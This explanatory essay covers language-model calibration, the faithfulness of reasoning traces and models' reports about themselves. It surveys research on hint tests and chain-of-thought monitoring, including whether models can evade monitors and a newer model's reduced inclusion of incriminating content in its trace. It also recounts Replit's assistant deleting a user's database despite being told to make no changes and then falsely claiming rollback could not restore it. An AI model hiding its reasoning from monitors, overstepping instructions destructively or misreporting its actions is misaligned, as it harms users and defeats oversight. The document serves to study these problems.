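Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, a correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a correct answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.285.

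If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.24, both better than before. But readers could no longer use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check first. This matters little here, because the answers at 90% were no more accurate than the rest.

How well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The last row of this table shows a model that also gets six answers right, but has five of them in the 90% group:

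| Stated confidence | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90%, five at 60% | 3 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All ten at 60% | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Five at 90%, five at 60% | 5 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.92 |

The last model has the worst calibration error of the three, but it is the most useful because a reader could accept the answers it gives with 90% confidence and look up the others. It also has the lowest Brier score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. A model gets the lowest average Brier score by stating the actual chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33.

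The ECE also depends on how researchers form the groups. Putting all ten of the last model's answers into one group would lower its ECE from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

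According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Later work showed that models often lose this calibration in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, among other sources, for the decline.

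A June 2026 paper measures how well confidence matches accuracy in six open models. It calculates confidence from the token probabilities of all four options in MMLU questions, first for the pretrained version of each model and then for the post-trained version in the chat format that products use.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
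| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.16 on average, and the chat format accounts for only about 0.03 of that.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own. They placed each of the four options in either the model's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The models' confidence in answers in their own messages averaged 18 points higher when they gave percentages and 27 points higher when they used a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

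Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers in the model's messages, and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's messages, depending on how the researchers asked.

This does not necessarily contradict the research on sycophancy, because here the user's message only listed an answer, without claiming to believe it. The request for a percentage also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain part of the gap. Users can apply the finding by pasting an answer into a new conversation, without saying where it came from, and asking how likely it is to be correct.

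### Why models guess

A well-calibrated model can still generate false statements. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from other facts. If the training text doesn't mention a person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, and any date it generates will probably be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that a model's error rate after pretraining on facts such as people's birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times.

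A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is the better strategy at any confidence above zero. Developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

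Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and not answering scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is greater than L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Some tests already use a "net score" with a penalty of 1, on which o4-mini's result would be below −0.5.

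Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers, using an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for not answering. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, even though answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This is direct evidence of overconfidence in recalling facts, although all four models now have successors.

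Another test used a simple precaution, in which the model answered twice and declined if the two answers conflicted. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. When the penalties for wrong answers were stated, it raised the scores of all four models.

Other researchers give grading a smaller role. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that grading amplifies errors that theoretical limits and flawed data would cause anyway. It also says that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which gives models a second incentive to sound sure. Penalties in published tests would not remove that incentive.

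*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents the argument alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. By contrast, one of Kalai's co-authors claims in a talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Both claims can be true, because a model that declines to answer avoids stating a falsehood without giving the correct answer.

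Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests instead of on the companies that choose to optimize for them. A developer could penalize wrong answers in its own training without waiting for public tests to change. It would still have to decide how cautious a chatbot should be by default, since people don't normally include a scoring rule with their questions.

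### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right, and the researchers repeated the test three times. One volunteer took it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

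The fourth column below, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. For an accuracy of a, that score is a × (1 − a).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
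| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
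| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score. Gemini got more questions right, but Claude's confidence better separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, as shown by its larger improvement over constant confidence. By ECE, GPT-5 at standard effort was the best-calibrated model, but the volunteer was better calibrated than any of the models.

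ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and stating 25% each time. That is an odd standard, because it rewards knowing nothing and admitting it. The model in the worked example that stated 60% for everything was perfectly calibrated and still scored 0.24. Claude Opus 4.1 fails their standard, but its confidence was more useful than a constant would have been. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly by any standard. It mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right.

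The GPT-5 rows differ in their `reasoning_effort` setting. Low effort gave the worst Brier score of the three, but the difference between standard and high effort is smaller than the variation between runs.

On the questions that almost nobody could answer, models tended to give a confidence of 25% but were right far more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence. Another possible explanation is that the wording of the options contained clues, although a volunteer got only 28% of these questions right. One person wrote all the questions, which are private, so outsiders can't check them for clues.

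### Hard questions and easy ones

In a May 2026 study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and when judging whether other answers were invented. Nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading comprehension questions.

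The researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also stated how likely its guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which varied the difficulty without changing the subject. The researchers took the real probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence for harder questions, but not by enough. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

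The study tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models, none of them current. The reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. Their confidence also followed the real probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the chat group included older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

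The researchers discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score them. Chatbot users are more likely to see doubt expressed in words like these than as a percentage.

### Reasoning models that are nearly always sure

A reasoning model can still state almost the same confidence for every answer. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) had three small open models answer each of a large set of mathematics questions ten times. The models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

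Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. One method, RLCR, gives the model a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The model therefore scores highest on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being correct. But it learns only from the confidence levels it tries. If it nearly always states 95%, it rarely learns that 40% would have scored higher on a hard question. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

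The researchers' solution, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before RLCR. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated with each answer with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is correct, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the target is 80% for a correct answer and 30% for a wrong one. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it gets practice at stating low confidence.

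### New subjects and changed contexts

Calibration is averaged over many answers, so overconfidence on one topic can cancel out underconfidence on another. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, half about geography and half about tax law. If it gets 95% of the geography questions and 65% of the tax questions right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its stated confidence is 15 points too high for someone who asks only about tax.

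Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the effect of a new subject directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
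| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

All three kinds of training reduced calibration error on the other subjects, but it remained about twice as high as on mathematics. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the error there, but the model's confidence became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A company could therefore truthfully report better calibration even though readers would have a harder time deciding which answers to check. The model is small, and the training may transfer better to other subjects in larger commercial models.

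Changing the context can disrupt a model's calibration even when the subject stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed a model's confidence in an answer by moving the answer from one message to another. A company's instructions, a stored memory or an hour of conversation could have similar effects, but these 2026 studies used short prompts without the hidden context of a consumer chatbot. Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many such faults are hard or impossible to detect from single answers, because each answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer to a related question.

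In the earlier example of a leading question, a "yes" made the claim 82% likely if the wording was neutral, but only 66% likely if the user had hinted at the answer they wanted. If the model had learned to state 82% and didn't lower it for the leading question, its confidence would be 16 points too high.

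## Whether the reasoning a model shows is what produced its answer

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace seems to give readers the reasons for an answer, which a numerical confidence does not. Readers who can see it might hope to use it to check the answer, as a teacher checks the working in an exam.

Suppose ChatGPT had shown one of the two colleagues a trace in which it went through the API's parameters, found none for reasoning and concluded "no". If that search produced the answer, the colleague could look for the mistake in it. But a stored memory or the phrasing of the question might have produced the "no" instead. The model might then have written much the same list of parameters, and a mistake in the list would not explain the answer.

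### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but writes two sensible paragraphs about income, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A reasoning trace that reads "the user seems to want B, so B" might be faithful, but it gives readers no reason to believe B.

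*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to a model's answer, one through the reasoning trace that comes before it and one that bypasses the trace. The second route is possible because the question is still in the context when the model writes its final answer, so the model can get the answer directly from the question. A trace that the model bypassed can still be a good argument for the answer, and readers can't tell from the text which route the model took. To find out, researchers change something in the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

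### The hint test

One widely used experiment changes the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning traces mention the hint. If a researcher asks 500 questions, 120 answers switch to the hinted option, and 48 of those 120 traces mention the hint, the rate is 48/120, or 40%.

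Some of those answers might have switched by chance. Suppose asking again without a hint moves 20 answers to the same option. The hint then accounts for only about 100 of the 120 switches. If all 48 mentions are among those 100, the rate is 48%. Young (2026) used a temperature of zero in *Lie to Me*, which makes such switches rarer.

The test also misses any influence that doesn't change the answer. A hint might make a model more confident in the option it had already chosen, or change its argument for that option, but the researcher would discard the case.

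A trace that mentions the hint can still be misleading. It can mention the professor, include a promise to solve the problem independently, and then reach the professor's answer through a bad argument. Whether this counts as faithful depends on the scoring rule. Even a trace that openly relies on the professor may include a page of chemistry that had no effect on the answer. Because researchers plant the hints, the test can't detect influences they didn't think of.

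### Two experiments from 2023

Young writes that Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the answers in worked examples. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

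Lanham and colleagues instead cut each reasoning trace short, after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for an immediate answer. If a model gives the same answer after half a trace as after all of it, the second half made no difference to the answer. They used a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its traces averaged only four sentences.

The reasoning trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of those sets, the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so it rarely needed one.

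The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed the 24% in the trace to 20%. The model continued from the altered figure to 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake changed the model's answer, so the model was clearly using the trace.

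Two further tests checked whether a trace might help the model for reasons other than its meaning. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone was not enough to help. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights was more likely than the larger model to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could more often answer confidently without the trace. Readers may therefore learn less about a better model's answers from its traces. All of these models are old, and the researchers could not check their tests against any independent record of how the models reached their answers.

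### Rates by model and by hint

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied the hint test to newer models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that a trace is complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

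In March 2026, Young reported a much larger test of 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong options. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

The table gives the results for each hint under two scoring methods. It leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the target option to position A, because that hint changed only 186 answers and added no text that could be mentioned in a trace.

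| Hint | What the model read | Switched answers | Faithful, single judge | Faithful, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
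| Unethical information | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The single judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as faithful, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models. A trace containing "the professor believes B, but I'll work it out myself" would therefore count as faithful, which probably explains most of the 43-point gap for the professor hint. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, though some models' traces were typically several times longer.

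Young's figures don't support his claim that relative rankings remain stable across the two scoring methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models under the single judge and first under the other method. The professor hint goes from the second-lowest rate to the highest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 study and either 74.8% or 94.8% in this one, depending on the scoring method. Young attributes the difference between the studies to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different scoring criteria. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hint and scoring rule were used.

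According to the single judge's scores, models most often mentioned hints that involved cheating, perhaps because developers train them to flag wrongdoing. They least often mentioned the consistency hint, which is the closest of the five to what a chatbot's memory might add to the context.

### What reaches the reader

Most readers never see the full trace. Young searched the traces and final answers for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap was smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 99.3% and 79.9%. Keyword searches are too rough to measure the gap exactly, but GPT-OSS-120B's 93-point gap is too large for that to explain.

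Young describes the models as suppressing the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, a reader given only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have seen no sign of the hint, even though it appeared in nearly all of the model's traces.

Anyone who runs an open model can read its full reasoning trace, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the programming interfaces for Claude and OpenAI's models return only a short summary. A summary can omit a hint mentioned in the trace, and users can't check it against the full trace. Someone who receives a forwarded answer usually gets neither the summary nor the trace.

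How much a reader can infer from a missing mention depends on whether they see the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint in the hidden context determined an answer, then finds no mention of one. Suppose also that neither traces nor answers ever mention a hint that had no effect. If traces mention hints that determined the answer 70% of the time, the chance falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 23%, for a reader who sees the trace. If answers mention such hints 29% of the time, the chance falls only to 42% for a reader who sees just the answer. If the model's answers never mention hints, it stays at 50%.

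Readers could instead tell the model to report anything in the context that might sway it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models, including closed ones. When told only to think step by step, GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. These figures are not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every response, including correct answers in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose.

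Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta told them to look for hints and report them, every response in the main experiment counted as mentioning one. But when there was no hint, 68.2% of responses also counted as mentioning one. The scoring program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it may have counted responses such as "I see no hints".

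The instruction may also do harm. In a separate comparison, models given the instruction answered 27.7% of questions correctly and followed the misleading hint in 53.2% of answers, compared with 43.6% and 29.5% without the instruction. Mehta warns that the questions were not matched between conditions, which could account for part of the difference.

### Writing a reason into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the influence in the reasoning trace itself. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

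The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. In one version the sentence gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. In the other it gave an extreme reason, a hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

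| Model | Included the item, trace unaltered | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

A single sentence in a trace can therefore determine what the answer contains. But when asked about the omission, the models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a range of fields. Someone who saw only the list and asked why would have received a sensible explanation that differed from the reason in the trace.

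The disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every altered trace, including those where the model had still listed the item and had no omission to explain. With the plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of 56.4% of its lists. If all its disclosures came from those cases, its rate would be 35.3/56.4, or 63%. The same correction gives only 7% for the extreme reason. The finding is therefore much more secure for extreme reasons than for plausible ones.

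The experiment shows that text in a trace can steer an answer, but the traces models write unaided may still omit some of what steers their answers.

### Steps that look important

Even when a trace does lead to the answer, most of its steps may make no measurable difference. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this step by step. They stopped a trace after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The change from one step to the next is what they call the step's advantage:

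advantage = P(same answer | trace including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

In one step of a geometry problem, the model suggested that the setup might contain an error. This step had an advantage of zero, meaning that it did not change the probability of the model's final answer. In a later, similarly worded step, the model suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

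Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps qualified in the traces of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They had other language models pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model did better than chance but scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements.

Training models for this task helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in traces that ended in a correct one. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognize than the step that solves a problem. They did not test human readers.

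Advantage shows where the answer became more or less likely, so a step with no advantage may still be necessary. A calculation may need the step, but if the model would have written an equivalent one anyway, it doesn't change the probability of the answer.

Du and colleagues also tested how a hint changes this measurement. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, with or without a hint suggesting otherwise. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and only 15% with it. In most cases the hint had apparently determined the answer before the trace began, so a trace could mention the hint, and pass the hint test, without affecting the answer.

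Research on models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict whether a model would use a hint before it had written any of its trace, and that their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole trace.

### When the model needs the trace

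Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the failures occur because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. When the model can copy the professor's answer from the question, the trace only justifies a choice it has already made. But if a task is too hard to do without writing down the intermediate steps, the model has to include them in the trace, where a reader can follow them. Du and colleagues attribute a similar view to Sydney Von Arx (2025) of METR, an organization that tests AI models.

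The results from 2023 fit this argument. A trace improved accuracy most on the algebra problems, from 28% to 43%, and the answers to those problems also depended most on the trace. In Emmons and colleagues' own experiments, where the model needed the trace, a monitor that read the traces caught what it was meant to detect every time or nearly every time.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept that the distinction is useful but find it too coarse. A model may need the trace to reach an answer without needing it to take account of a particular fact. Their main example is a test in which a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then deleted one fact, such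 as the patient's sex, and compared large numbers of answers with and without it. The share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced is at least

(P(correct | fact included) − P(correct | fact deleted)) / P(correct | fact included)

Suppose the model diagnoses correctly 50% of the time when the question includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The patient's sex then influenced at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%, of the correct diagnoses. If only 1% of the traces behind correct diagnoses use the patient's sex in the reasoning, the influence appears in the traces at most a twentieth as often as it occurred.

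Qwen3-8B's results were close to this invented case. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never named either as a reason in its traces. The model needed the traces to reach these diagnoses, so it was not using them to justify answers it already had.

The influence seems to have worked through the reasoning. When the researchers added the missing fact only after the model had reached an answer, the fact had 7% of its full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. A fact can apparently shift the reasoning slightly at many points without becoming a step a reader could find.

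Bürger and colleagues expect a trace to become informative about a factor when the model has to spend many consecutive tokens working on it, but they haven't tested this. Their largest model had 31 billion weights, and they used diagnoses as a stand-in for the more dangerous behaviour that worries safety researchers. Their method also can't tell whether the patient's sex influenced any particular diagnosis, because the model would have reached some of the same diagnoses without it. A reader can't use a rate measured this way to decide whether a single trace is complete.

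The type of question is a better guide. In a long calculation, readers can check the steps, and the answer probably depends on them. The colleagues' question about the API needed little reasoning, and a remembered fact or a leading phrase could have influenced the answer without appearing in the trace. A trace that does mention such an influence is still a useful lead, as it was for the users who found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump.

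A newer model's reasoning trace may be less informative than an older one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there.

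## What a model can report about itself

People often ask a chatbot to explain a puzzling answer. Two incidents from the summer of 2025 show how unreliable its explanation can be.

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users asked Grok why, and Gizmodo (2025) collected three of its answers. One gave "inappropriate posts" as the reason. Another attributed the suspension to a statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, though Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots. According to the third, there had been no suspension. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists further explanations, including technical bugs and wrong answers that users had reported. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

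The reason for Grok's suspension is still unclear, because X gave no official explanation and Musk had an interest in playing the matter down. Gizmodo's article gives "inappropriate posts" as the reason and seems to attribute the phrase to X, but the same words also appear in Grok's reply. Gizmodo may therefore have reported a chatbot's guess about itself as fact.

A month earlier, a programming assistant from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was testing the assistant and had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a later post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.

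The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback includes database changes. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that, according to Replit's chief executive, the assistant lacked access to the right internal documents. SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the false claim to "hallucination". Both explanations can be true, since a model without the documentation may generate a plausible answer.

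### Where the information could come from

The assistant also admitted running a command that changed the database, and said that it had "panicked". Its three statements could have come from quite different places:

| Statement | Subject | Possible origin | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran `npm run db:push` without permission | Text in its context | The record of its commands and Lemkin's instructions | Read the record |
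| Rollback could not restore the database | The product | Training text, or documentation if the software supplied it | Read the documentation, or try the rollback |
| It panicked | Its internal processing | Perhaps its internal activity, perhaps only the way people explain such mistakes | Nothing in the conversation can settle it |

The admission about the command was probably the most reliable of the three, because a model can copy from a record in its context. But a model can also misreport what its context contains. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger started a new conversation and got ChatGPT to apologize for earlier advice about hiring a giraffe, which it had never given. The request for an apology implied a mistake, and ChatGPT accepted this. An angry question from Lemkin could have produced "panicked" in the same way. The Stack notes that he didn't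 publish his exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

A model's information about its maker or the product has to come from its training text, a web search or whatever the software adds to the context. Grok had no access to the reason X suspended the account unless one of these sources contained it. Its answers may have drawn on guesses that users had posted. AFP also reports that when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, which could have been guessed from news coverage.

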